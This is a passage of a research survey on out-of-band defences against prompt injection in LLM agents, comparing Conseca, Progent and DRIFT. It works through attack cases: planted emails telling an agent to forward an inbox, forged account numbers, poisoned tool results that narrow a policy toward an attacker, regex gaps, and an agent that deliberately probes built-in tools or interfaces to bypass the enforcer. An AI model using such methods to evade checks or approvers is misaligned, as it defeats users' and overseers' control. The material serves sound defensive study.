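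In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems, including Conseca and Progent, and concluded that the assignment of trust is "under-specified in every system we surveyed". They object that these systems trust whatever the user enters, even though someone could trick her into pasting an attacker's text. They also object that FIDES, which attaches trust labels to data, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. They expect real deployments to go wrong over details such as which email header or which part of a document to trust.

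The authors work for a company that makes agent security tools, and the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed. The criticism is also a little unfair to Conseca, since Tsai and Bagdasarian list what their prototype trusts, but they don't offer a method for making that list. In their conference slides, they include "What is trusted context?" among the open questions and suggest only that a text's source could be one signal.

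A fairly simple solution to the forgotten-label problem is to treat everything as untrusted until someone marks it as trusted. A forgotten label would then make the policy less precise or block part of a task, but it wouldn't let an attacker's text through.

### Remedies and their costs

Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest sanitised formats for tool results. A mail tool could give the generator a date, a category from a fixed list and a sender from the company directory, while the subject and body went only to the agent. An attacker would find it hard to fit an instruction into a field such as a date. But the generator would lose the free text, which often describes the actions the agent needs to take. A well-formed field can also contain a false value, since an attacker's account number has the same format as a landlord's.

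The summariser can also be told to leave out account numbers and addresses. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the generator never included an attacker's account or address that the summary had left out, but some policies were still unsafe because they permitted payments to any recipient. With a prompt designed to suppress these details, the policy still permitted the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking cases.

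A better model might seem to be the answer, but Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go on. Take a record containing an account number, such as a rent notice. Let `p_real` be the probability that the policy permits a payment to that account when a legitimate source wrote the record, and `p_forged` the probability when the attacker did. Then:

```
p_real − p_forged ≤ d
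```

Here `d` is the total variation distance between everything the system reads in the two cases. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who copies the format of real notices and picks a plausible account number can reduce `d` towards 0. The system must then accept forged notices about as often as real ones. Planted instructions are easier to detect because a real rent notice doesn't contain instructions for an AI agent. This fits the results with newer summarisers. To detect false facts, the system needs some information about who wrote the text.

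Fei and colleagues therefore propose keeping the user's messages separate from everything else. The software tags each message cryptographically when it arrives, and after compaction it gives the generator only the tagged messages, complete and in order. The agent still reads the summary. If a message is missing or altered, the generator receives nothing and the policy permits no actions. In 40 AgentDojo runs with attacks, no attacker action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary.

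This scheme seems to have little effect on task completion. With the summary supplied as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of 40 tasks under the scheme and 18 without it. Compaction itself had a larger effect, since the agent completed 27 tasks with the full conversation.

The scheme has gaps. Someone who can corrupt the stored messages can't loosen the policy but can stop the agent from working. Text that the user pastes in still gets a valid tag. In 5 or 6 of the 40 runs, depending on the set-up, the policy would have permitted the attacker's action because the user's request didn't specify the recipient. If the user says "pay the account in the notice", for example, the generator has no trusted source for the account number. A developer could also authenticate the source of the notice, but would have to do this field by field, because a trusted tool can return text that someone else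 wrote.

### Requests that point to something unread

Isolation works badly for requests such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email. The generator can tell that the agent must read an email, but not whether the manager wants a meeting moved, a file deleted or a report sent to a client. A better model wouldn't help much, because it still couldn't read the email.

Some requests are only partly open. Narisetty and colleagues mention a user who asks the agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to her calendar. The generator can permit the calendar tool and no other tool that changes data, even though the date and the attendees are unknown. A planted instruction could then make the agent add a false meeting, but couldn't make it send out the contents of the inbox. The manager's email is much harder because even the tools the agent will need are unknown.

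One option is a broad policy that permits whatever a manager might ask for. The agent can then finish the job, but a hijacked agent has the same permissions. Something like this probably happened in Conseca's test with the task "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The generator hadn't read any of the emails, so it must have permitted forwarding without knowing whether a genuine email contained that request.

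The system can instead allow the agent only to read, as Progent's first policy for Alice's to-do list does. If the system never expands that policy, the agent can report what the email asks for but can't act on it. The user could then read the report and make a new request in her own words, such as "post the summary to my Slack", which would give the generator a trusted description of the task. This is safe as long as she notices anything odd in the report, but she has to do part of the work she wanted to delegate.

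Asking the user to approve the actions saves her from writing that second request. Narisetty and colleagues object that this lets the attacker try to deceive the user and leads to approval fatigue. One question per task should be less tiring than constant prompts, particularly if it gives the exact recipient or amount. But the user may have no independent way to check an account number she first sees in the question.

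If the mail system can verify the sender, a developer could also declare the manager's emails trusted and let the generator read them. This would suit a manager who writes her own instructions. It would fail when she forwards a client's message or an attacker takes over her account, because the generator would then treat an outsider's text as trusted.

The remaining choice is to start with a narrow policy and revise it after the agent has read the email, as Progent does. The model that proposes the revision reads untrusted content, so isolation no longer protects it. Progent relies instead on its check for added permissions. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem in the area, and they know of no principled account of which ones a system can secure.

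## What enforcement guarantees and what must still be trusted

A policy protects the user only if something applies it to every tool call. In Conseca and Progent, an enforcer that contains no language model does this. Progent checks tool calls because all of an agent's external effects go through them. Tool calls also have a fixed structure that code can test, unlike the agent's reasoning.

### Checking one tool call

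Progent's enforcer takes the current policy and the proposed call, and works through four steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the agent wants to call.
2. It tests the `forbid` rules, putting the call's actual argument values into each rule's conditions. If one matches, the enforcer blocks the call and returns that rule's fallback, normally a message with the reason.
3. It tests the `allow` rules in the same way. If one matches, the call runs unchanged.
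4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and returns a default message.

Suppose that Alice's policy for urgent work email, in Progent's format, has one extra rule that forbids email to `all-staff@work.com`. With Alice as the sender each time, the enforcer would treat five calls like this:

| Proposed call | What matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email to `bob@work.com`, subject "Re: urgent server problem" | The `allow` rule | Runs |
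| Email to `all-staff@work.com`, subject "urgent" | The `forbid` rule | Blocked |
| Email to `bob@work.com`, subject "Re: Server down since 6am" | Nothing | Blocked by default |
| `delete_email` | Nothing, since no rule covers this tool | Blocked by default |
| Email to `eve@work.com.evil.org`, subject "urgent" | The `allow` rule | Runs |

The enforcer works correctly in all five cases. The last email reaches an outsider because the pattern in the policy lacks a `$`.

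In the published algorithm, a message attached to an `allow` rule never reaches the agent, because a call that fails the rule's conditions goes on to the default. But Shi and colleagues write that the reason returned to the agent can explain which condition the arguments violated, so their software may return explanations that the algorithm does not.

Conseca's `is_allowed` is simpler because each tool has a single entry in the policy. The function checks whether the agent may run the tool, then compares each argument with its pattern. After up to ten failures in a row, the agent in Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype stops and returns "could not complete". Progent's algorithm limits only the total number of steps.

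The ten-failure limit stops a confused agent from wasting time, but it probably adds little security. The count presumably restarts when a command succeeds, so a hijacked agent could avoid the limit by running harmless commands between its attempts.

### The guarantee

Shi and colleagues write `P(c)` for the result of applying policy `P` to a tool call `c`. If the policy permits the call, `P(c)` is simply `c`. Otherwise it is the fallback. They define the allowed set as all the calls that come through unchanged:

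```
A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }
```

A call is in `A(P)` if no `forbid` rule matches it and at least one `allow` rule does. If a policy only permits reading email, `A(P)` contains only calls to `read_emails`. Alice's policy permits any text in the body of an email, so its `A(P)` is practically endless, and a reviewer can read the rules but can't list all the calls they permit.

Enforcement guarantees that no call outside `A(P)` runs, where `P` is the policy in force when the agent makes the call. Tsai and Bagdasarian state an equivalent guarantee for Conseca.

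This guarantee doesn't ensure that `A(P)` is the right set. Let `W` be the set of calls that the user would want the agent to make for this task. An attacker could exploit any call in `A(P)` but not in `W`, like the email to `evil.org`. If a call is in `W` but not in `A(P)`, like the reply about the server, the agent can't do that part of the work. The guarantee holds however much the two sets differ, even if the policy permits every call.

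Code can't check `A(P)` against `W`, because nobody can write `W` down in advance. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026) run into the same problem when they try to define security for AI systems the way cryptographers do. Their definitions depend on a test of whether an output is correct, useful and harmless, and they stress that no program can implement that test. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that a policy can only be as good as the generator's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the actions the task requires.

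The papers on both designs describe enforcement as deterministic, meaning that the same policy and the same call always produce the same answer. This is valuable because a persuasive email can't change the enforcer's decision. But the policy itself isn't deterministic, since the generator is a language model and may write different rules for the same request on another run. Villa and colleagues describe both systems as "deterministic enforcement of non-deterministic policies", which seems right.

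Shi and colleagues argue against relying on the agent for security partly because small changes in wording can change a model's decisions even when the meaning stays the same. The same argument applies to the model that writes the policy. "Summarise my unread email" and "what's new in my inbox?" should produce the same `A(P)`, but neither design ensures that they do.

### What has to work

A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. Tsai and Bagdasarian list theirs:

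- the user's direct input, such as the request;
- the context that the developer has marked as trusted;
- the policy generator;
- the enforcement code;
- the developer's integration of Conseca with the agent.

The agent doesn't have to be trusted. This is the main benefit of the design, since the agent is the component that reads the stranger's email.

The guarantee depends only on the enforcement code and the integration, but the other three items on the list determine whether it is useful. If the user pastes an attacker's text into her request, or the generator misjudges the task, the enforcer still blocks everything outside `A(P)`, but `A(P)` may now include a payment to the attacker.

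The tools probably have to be trusted too. The enforcer can check a tool's name and arguments, but not what the tool does with them. If a third-party tool for summarising documents also sends a copy to its maker, the enforcer cannot detect this. A tool that runs programs is a harder case, because one permitted call can have almost any effect.

Integration also requires the enforcer to interpret each command the same way as the tool that runs it. Conseca's prototype assumes that the agent puts optional arguments last and in the correct order, but a hijacked agent may not. If the enforcer and the email tool interpreted an unusual command differently, the enforcer could check one recipient while the tool sent the message to another.

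Progent relies on much the same parts. Shi and colleagues criticise Conseca for having a model generate policies "without deterministic verification", and say that Progent's structured rules allow such a check. But Progent's check compares an updated policy with the previous one, so it doesn't cover the first policy. A mistake there would pass unchecked, as it would in Conseca.

### The enforcer as a reference monitor

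Security engineers judge components like the enforcer by the standard requirements for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access against a policy. It must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues trace these requirements to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, and apply them to defences for AI agents.

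Whether the enforcer is always invoked depends on how the developer installs it. Progent has a library mode, in which the developer wraps the agent's tools in checking code, and a proxy mode, in which the user redirects the agent's connections through a separate program. The proxy needs no changes to the agent, so it can work even with closed-source products. But it only receives calls to tools outside the agent, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect built-in tools. If a coding agent has a built-in command line, the most dangerous calls may never reach the enforcer. Library mode can cover built-in tools if the developer wraps every one.

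Anderson warned in 1972 that there was little chance of making a system secure later if it hadn't been designed to be secure from the start. He was writing about shared military computers, but the gap in proxy mode is an example of the same problem.

The threat models of both designs assume that the attacker can't alter the enforcer. This assumption is reasonable for an outsider who can only send emails, but it needs more care when the agent can run commands on the machine where the enforcer runs. In proxy mode, for example, the user approves policy changes and configures standing policies through the proxy's programming interface. The developer has to make sure that the agent can't reach that interface, or the agent could approve its own requests.

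The enforcer is small enough for an expert to review in a reasonable time. Progent's algorithm for checking a call takes eight lines of pseudocode, though the real program also depends on a JSON Schema library. The policy generator, however, is a large language model, and nobody can verify such a model by reading it. Narisetty and colleagues likewise say that a policy written by a language model "strains verifiability".

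One defence of these designs is that the classical demands apply to the mechanism that enforces a policy, not to whoever writes it, and a human administrator is also too complex to verify. But an administrator writes rules once, and colleagues can review them before thousands of people rely on them, whereas a policy generator writes new rules for every request, usually with no reviewer. Verifying the policies would be easier than verifying the model because they are short, and Conseca's written reasons are meant to help. Even so, Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that generated policies are less auditable than those experts write by hand.

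Testing can't fully replace verification. Anderson discussed "tiger teams", experts hired to break into computer systems, and argued that a failed break-in shows only that this team didn't find a flaw, not that the system is secure. Progent's low attack success rates on AgentDojo are good evidence that generated policies stop the attacks in that suite, but they can't show that the generator won't write a dangerous rule for some other request.

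### Guarding a model with another model

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that he didn't know how to fix the problem but was "very confident" that adding more AI was the wrong approach. His examples were models that screen a system's input or output. An attacker who can write text that fools the main model can probably write text that fools the screening model too.

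Villa and colleagues make a similar objection to Conseca. They describe an "LM-to-secure-LM" paradox, in which one language model (LM) protects another from an attack that works on both. They argue that this gives the attacker another target. They also say that Conseca implicitly assumes its policy generator is safe, and that this assumption undermines its guarantees.

I think the objection is much weaker against a policy generator than against a screening model.

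A screening model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can keep rewording it until something gets through. A well-isolated generator never reads that text, so rewording it can't change the policy. In the simplest case, the generator finishes the policy before the agent opens the first email. The word "implicitly" is also unfair, since Tsai and Bagdasarian name the generator among the things they trust.

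The reply depends on the stated assumption that the generator is isolated, but conversation summaries and mislabelled tool results have already carried attackers' text into Progent's generator. The reply also covers only attacks, and a generator that has read nothing malicious can still write a bad rule.

Villa and colleagues' own theorem supports a moderate version of the objection. They study a system in which one model proposes outputs and another filters them, and they say Conseca fits this pattern. The theorem states that the combined system is secure if each model is secure for its own part of the job. This justifies splitting the problem up, but it assumes that the filter is secure, which is the point in dispute. So a policy generator does move the problem, but to a place where the attacker has much less influence.

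Some agents may not need a model to write their policies. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that existing access controls could suit agents with a limited purpose, which would remove the risk that a model invents a bad rule, but this doesn't help a general-purpose assistant.

### A hijacked agent that stays inside the policy

Villa and colleagues raise another problem, which they call adversarial planning. The agent and the policy generator both see the user's request and the tool documentation. A hijacked agent could therefore work out roughly what the policy permits and propose a series of calls that each look harmless but together achieve the attacker's goal.

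A hijacked agent may not need to predict the policy, because the enforcer gives reasons for its refusals. If Conseca blocks an email and returns the reason that the subject must contain "urgent", the agent can add the word and try again. Withholding these reasons would also hinder agents that have not been hijacked, which need them to finish their tasks.

Knowing the policy doesn't let the agent go beyond it. `A(P)` stays the same size whether or not the agent can predict it, and a call to an outside address still fails if the policy permits only colleagues. But knowing the policy does help the agent quickly find calls that the policy permits and the user wouldn't want. A tight policy leaves few of these, so this is mostly a problem with loose policies.

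Sequences of calls are the exception, because both enforcers check one call at a time. A call in `A(P)` normally stays permitted however often the agent repeats it. Suppose a policy limits payments with `amount <= 50` but leaves the recipient open. A hijacked agent could make 100 payments of 50, and the enforcer would allow each one. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this gap with the example of an agent that floods inboxes with individually harmless emails. They would like policies to cover whole sequences, such as a rule that the agent may reply only if the sender asked for a response. Such rules are hard to write because the number of possible sequences is enormous and their length may have no limit.

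The enforcer also doesn't track where an argument's content came from, so it can't tell a genuine reply from a copy of Alice's inbox. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent's proxy checks names and arguments without following the data behind them.

It is unclear how often this would work in practice. Villa and colleagues present adversarial planning as an argument and don't test it. Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should test attacks that use only authorised actions.

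### An agent that oversteps on its own

Tsai and Bagdasarian assume a well-meaning agent that sometimes makes mistakes. But an agent could also exceed its task deliberately, without any attacker prompting it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. The enforcer checks each call against the policy the same way whether the agent is following instructions in a stranger's email, making a mistake or pursuing a goal of its own. If the policy leaves out `send_email` and every call goes through the enforcer, the agent can't send email.

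The assumptions behind the guarantee are harder to rely on when the agent itself is trying to get past a restriction. An outsider who plants text in an email has to hope that the agent finds a way around the enforcer, but a capable agent can search for one deliberately, by trying built-in tools, local programming interfaces or scripts that do more than their names suggest. Gaps in the integration that seem minor against prompt injection could then matter a great deal. The developer would need to contain the agent in other ways too, such as running it under an account that has no access to the enforcer.

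Isolating the generator also helps less when an agent oversteps without any prompting from an attacker, because isolation works by keeping an attacker's text out of the generator's input. In most of their experiments, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy generator. If a model tends to take more permissions than a task needs, a second copy of it may well write policies that are too permissive. Using a different model as the generator would reduce that risk, although two models with similar training could share the same tendency.

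## Updating the policy after the agent has read untrusted content

Progent can update the policy while the agent works, which helps with requests such as carrying out the tasks in an email. To draft an update, the policy generator has to read what the agent found. The generator is then no longer isolated, and an attacker who can get text to the agent can also get text to the generator.

In Progent, by Shi and colleagues, the model may propose any change to the policy. Ordinary code then checks whether the change adds permissions, and Progent applies an addition only after approval. Conseca has no equivalent step because it writes one policy per request and does not update it.

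### The to-do email, step by step

Progent's main example is the request to carry out the actions in Alice's email, "TODOs for the week". The policy goes through five versions:

| Policy | What the agent has just received | Change to the policy | The agent's next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user's request | Allows only `search_emails`, with that sender and subject | Finds the email |
| P2 | The list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack | Adds `read_emails`, `get_slack_info` and `send_slack_msg` | Looks up the user's Slack handle |
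| P3 | The handle, `alice` | Limits `send_slack_msg` to `alice` | Reads the 20 most recent emails |
| P4 | The emails, one of which says to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com` | None | Tries to email the inbox to Eve, and the enforcer blocks it |
| P5 | The enforcer's refusal | None | Posts the summary to `alice` on Slack |

P4 can stay the same as P3 in two ways. The model that drafts the update may recognise the injection and propose no change. If it instead follows the injection and proposes adding `send_email`, the code detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

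The change from P1 to P2 also adds tools in response to an email. Shi and colleagues say that legitimate and malicious requests for permissions arrive through the same channel, and their code handles both the same way. The approver has to know that the user asked the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email but nothing in Eve's.

### The update procedure

After a tool call, Progent works through up to four steps:

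1. A model call, the update check, decides whether the result could require a change to the policy. It receives the user's request, the list of tools and the tool call, but not the result. Looking up a Slack handle should produce a yes, and sending an email should normally produce a no.
2. If the answer is yes, a drafting call receives the same information plus the result and the current policy, P. It writes a new policy, P′. The prompt allows it to narrow the rules for security or widen them for actions the task needs.
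3. A solver tests whether P′ permits any tool call that P doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, Progent applies P′ immediately. Otherwise the approver decides, and P stays in force if the approver refuses.

Shi and colleagues keep the result out of the update check so that malicious text can't influence the decision to update. This means the drafting call reads outside text less often, but it doesn't protect the call when it does read such text. They also leave the standing policies out of the update, so a hijacked drafting call can't delete a hand-written prohibition.

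### The solver test

The third step checks whether `A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`, meaning that P′ permits only calls that P already permitted. Code can't compare the two sets call by call because they are usually infinite. Progent instead uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a given set of conditions on numbers and text.

Suppose the two policies each have one rule:

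```
P:   allow send_money when { amount <= 100 }
P′:  allow send_money when { amount <= 50 and recipient == "landlord" }
```

To find out whether P′ adds anything, the solver looks for a call that P′ permits and P blocks:

```
(amount <= 50 and recipient == "landlord") and not (amount <= 100)
```

No number is both at most 50 and above 100, so P′ allows no call that P forbids, and the change from P to P′ is a narrowing. Going from P′ back to P is an expansion because it would newly allow a payment of 75 to the landlord.

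A change that looks stricter can still permit new calls. If a draft replaced the rule in P′ with `amount <= 20`, it would lower the limit but allow any recipient. It would newly permit a payment of 10 to a stranger, so it would need approval. Shi and colleagues' overview describes an expansion as a "strictly larger" allowed set, which would miss this case because neither set contains the other. Their definition of a narrowing correctly excludes this change, since it requires P to have permitted every call that P′ permits.

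The solver and the enforcer must also interpret text patterns the same way. Suppose the current rule for email recipients is `.*@work\.com$` and the draft replaces it with `bob@work\.com`. A solver that compares the pattern with the whole address would classify the change as narrowing the allowed recipients from everyone at the company to Bob. But the enforcer accepts a match anywhere in the address, so the new rule would allow `bob@work.com.evil.org`, which the old rule blocked.

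### Monotonic confinement

The resulting property is that, unless the approver accepts an expansion, each policy permits no more than the one before:

```
A(P1) ⊇ A(P2) ⊇ A(P3) ⊇ ...
```

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. If the approver never accepts an expansion, every call the agent makes during the task is one that P1 permitted, and the generator wrote P1 before reading any outside text. The attacker's words can then change later policies only by removing permissions. This holds even if the attacker fully controls the output of the drafting call.

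An accepted expansion becomes the new baseline. Once the approver accepts P2, the agent may read email and post to Slack for the rest of the task unless a later update removes those permissions.

The property has limits that follow from the published algorithm, although Shi and colleagues don't present them as findings. One is that the update check receives the tool call but not its result. A hijacked agent can put text in the call's arguments, for example by searching for "the policy needs updating, answer yes". The damage is probably small because a policy drafted after a wrong yes still has to pass the solver test, though a wrong no can leave a loose policy in place when it should have been tightened.

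Changes that narrow the policy are a more serious problem because Progent applies them without asking anyone. P2 doesn't limit who can receive the Slack message. Suppose the attacker makes the handle lookup return `eve`, which Progent's threat model allows. The drafting call then limits messages to `eve`, and the solver accepts this change because P2 already permitted messages to her.

The attacker formally gains no permission, but the policy now blocks the correct recipient. If the agent tries to message `alice`, the refusal message may list `eve` as the only allowed recipient. Even an agent that nobody has hijacked might then send the summary to Eve to comply. Correcting the rule requires an expansion, so the agent can't complete the task if the system refuses all expansions.

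### Four ways to handle expansions

Shi and colleagues compared four approver settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | First policy | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Accepted automatically | None | None | 2.5% |
| Deny all | Accepted automatically | Applied | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve all | Accepted automatically | Applied | Accepted | 1.0% |
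| Human review | A person edits it | Applied | A person decides | 0% |

Approving everything also gave higher utility than allowing no updates. Denying all expansions shouldn't raise utility, since the remaining updates can only remove permissions that the first policy granted.

Accepting every expansion is safer than never changing the policy, probably because updates also narrow the policy. The first policy often leaves a detail open, such as the recipient of a payment, and without updates an injection can exploit it until the task ends. An update may restrict the rule to the right recipient before the agent reads the malicious text. On AgentDojo, these narrowings seem to have stopped more attacks than the automatically approved expansions let through. Denying all expansions keeps the narrowings and avoids the bad approvals, which is consistent with its lower attack success rate.

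The difference is small in absolute terms. On the cases that Shi and colleagues kept, the two rates correspond to roughly 15 and 6 successful attacks, and chance could account for a few cases either way.

For the 0% result with human review, Shi and colleagues assumed an ideal reviewer with strong security awareness, who wouldn't allow payments to just anyone and would reject an expansion that added a malicious address. This reviewer also corrected the first policy, so the result isn't due to the expansion decisions alone. The experiment shows that Progent can express a policy that stops every attack in the test if somebody recognises the bad rules. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that real users would do much worse.

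Users might make better decisions if they were asked fewer questions. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates were expansions. At that rate, human review would take fairly little time, but there are reasons to expect a higher figure in practice. The other 94% includes drafts that left the set of permitted calls unchanged, since these count as narrowings. AgentDojo also contains few tasks like the to-do email. An agent that spends an afternoon debugging software will keep finding files it needs to open, and many of them will require an expansion.

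### What the approval covers

Expanding a Progent policy means approving a rule, which then permits every matching call. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, allows narrower exceptions. A separate reviewing model can deny an action, and the user can override the denial for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry. It sees the override but can still deny the action if its own policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

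Approving actions one at a time limits the damage from a single mistake, but the user has to answer more questions. For the to-do list, she would probably prefer to approve "read recent email and post to my Slack" once. She should still see the whole rule, because a request to allow `send_slack_msg` sounds harmless but could allow messages to anyone.

The system also has to execute what the approver saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reproduced attacks on four agent runtimes in which the agent obtained approval for one call and then submitted a different one. It recommends recording a cryptographic fingerprint of every argument and running the stored call, so the agent can't resubmit it with changes. For a Progent expansion, the equivalent would be to store the approved rule and apply exactly that text. The paper also recommends limiting the number of pending approvals and imposing a lockout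 after repeated denials, so a hijacked agent can't keep asking until someone gives in. All its approvers were simulated or language models, so it doesn't show how people respond to these measures.

### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a model judge changes to the policy but keeps tool results away from it. Before the agent reads anything, a planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of tools and a checklist for each tool's arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist should block a booking from London to New York, even though the booking tool is the right one.

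When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT's response depends on what the tool it calls does. A model sorts tools into those that read data, those that change it, and those that affect third parties, such as `send_email`. DRIFT automatically permits a departure that only reads data. For the other two kinds, another model looks at the request, the original plan and the steps taken so far, and judges whether the agent is still working on the user's task. If it approves, DRIFT adds the new step to the plan. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the experiments.

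In Progent's terms, the judging model is an approver. The attacker can't argue with it directly because it doesn't read the stranger's email, but it may have too little information to decide well. The planner is instructed to give the plan as a list of tool names, where a payment to the landlord looks the same as a payment to the attacker. The argument checklist is meant to catch the difference, but a tool that wasn't in the plan has no checklist yet.

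Permitting all reads is also risky. An earlier version of the Progent paper points out that a read-only tool can be dangerous if it opens health records or other private data. Some read-only tools can also leak data. For example, a hijacked agent could put stolen text in the address of a web page it fetches, where the site's owner would see it.

DRIFT has one more component, a filter. This is a model that reads each tool result and identifies instructions that conflict with the user's request, so that code can remove them before the agent sees the text. Li and colleagues added the components one at a time on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

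| Components | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and judge | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, judge and filter | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Filter only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

A fixed plan stops nearly all attacks but lowers utility by 20 points. Most of the loss comes from longer tasks, since task success drops sharply once a task needs three or more steps. Using the judge recovers 15 of the 20 points but more than doubles the attack success rate.

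Progent's updates had the opposite effect on attack success. A plausible reason is that DRIFT's judge can only add steps to the plan, whereas Progent's updates can also tighten the rules. The two experiments used different models, though, which complicates the comparison.

The filter brings attack success back down, but it has to read the attacker's text, so it has the weakness that Willison described in screening models. The to-do email is also difficult to filter, because the filter must keep Alice's instructions and remove a stranger's. Li and colleagues identified six AgentDojo tasks like this, where the real instructions are in outside text. DRIFT completed 17.8% of them, the undefended agent completed 25.7%, and CaMeL, a defence that fixes the whole plan in advance, completed none.

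Li and colleagues also compared DRIFT with Progent:

| Model and defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Progent | 76.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o, DRIFT | 71.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Progent | 54.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Progent and DRIFT perform about equally with GPT-4o, but Progent lets through far more attacks with the weaker model. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Progent's model has to decide when to update and then write a whole policy, while DRIFT's only has to classify tools and answer yes or no. They were testing their own system, and the filter probably explains part of the gap, but it seems right that an update step should fail less often with a weak model if it gives the model a simpler task.

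On AgentDojo without attacks, both defences used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended agent. The undefended agent used 0.82 million, DRIFT 2.37 million and Progent 2.60 million.

### Restricting what the judge sees

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that a general-purpose agent needs policy updates. In one of their examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to fix it. The agent discovers that the crash happens only in production and that the evidence is in an error log outside the source code. It can tell which files to change only after reading the log, so nobody could have listed them when the task began.

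A policy with branches, such as "if the call fails, read the documentation", helps with a few predictable problems. But it can't cover every possible error, and an attacker who controls the error message may be able to choose the branch. The updates that keep the agent useful also let untrusted data influence its policy, which Xiang and colleagues call a "security paradox".

They criticise Progent for giving unrestricted tool results to the model that updates the policy. This criticism applies to an earlier version of Progent, in which the model's draft took effect without a solver test. In the current version, a manipulated draft can't add permissions unless the approver accepts it, so the criticism now applies mainly when approval is automatic. They are also cautious about DRIFT, even though one of them helped write it. An attacker who can influence which tools the agent calls can still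 influence the list that the judge reads.

They propose using a model for these decisions but limiting what it sees and what it may decide. The judge would receive a structured record of the task and the proposed change, without the text that prompted the change. In the to-do example, it would see that the user asked for the actions in Alice's email and that the draft adds permission to email `eve@evil.com`. It wouldn't see the stranger's message, so the message couldn't persuade it. The attacker would still control some of what the judge sees, such as the address in the draft. A false account number in a draft would look as plausible to the judge as a real one.

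Another suggestion is for the agent to predict, before it opens a source, whether that source should contain instructions. If it should not, the system rejects any instructions found there. This would suit the to-do task well, because the user's request implies that Alice's email contains instructions, so the expansion to P2 could go ahead. Nothing in the request implies that the 20 recent emails contain instructions for the agent, so the system would reject the one about forwarding the inbox. The agent has to predict before it reads for the same reason that Progent's update check doesn't see the tool result.

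Xiang and colleagues haven't tested these proposals. They concede that using a model in the decision rules out a full formal guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks difficult. That may be the best available option for an agent with broad duties, but it gives up the formal guarantee that Progent has when it denies every policy expansion.

Some expansions would be hard to judge even with perfect information about the task. Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report, where the steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a script. Running the script is relevant to the task, the developer expects bug reports to contain such steps, and human developers often follow them without checking. But the script may also steal every password on the machine. Xiang and colleagues think the user or her organisation has to decide how much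 risk to accept in such cases, preferably when the task starts, so that the agent doesn't have to keep interrupting her.

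## Attacks aimed at the policy generator

An attacker who gets one bad rule into the policy has defeated the enforcer. How hard this is depends on when the generator writes the rule.

The first policy is the hardest to attack because the attacker's text has to reach the trusted input, as it did through conversation summaries in Fei and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker keeps rewriting a file name, a contact or a tool description until the generator produces the rule the attacker wants.

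Policy updates are easier to attack because the model that drafts them reads tool results. Most of the direct tests target Progent's update step.

Some newer defences also learn rules from attacks they have seen and apply them to later tasks. An attacker could try to teach such a system the wrong rule, and one study has tested this.

### Why fixed attacks are weak evidence

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed message telling the agent to do something for the attacker. It is older than Progent and isn't designed to get the harmful action added to a policy. The 1.0% attack success rate against Progent therefore shows that Progent stops an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

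Attackers who know which defence they face can succeed far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of these defences let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

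The study shows that a defence with a low score against fixed attacks may offer almost no protection against a determined attacker. It doesn't show that Progent would fail too, because, as *AutoDojo* points out, all 12 defences relied on prompting, training or filtering, and none restricted the agent's actions from outside.

Attackers can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The model in those tests was acting as an agent, but a model that drafts policy updates could have the same problem, since an attacker who can send one email can usually send more.

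Researchers use "adaptive" in two ways, which makes the tests harder to compare. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know the defence and design their attacks around it from attackers who refine their text by repeatedly querying the target. Most tests of Progent use attacks that are adaptive in only one of these senses.

### The Progent authors' test

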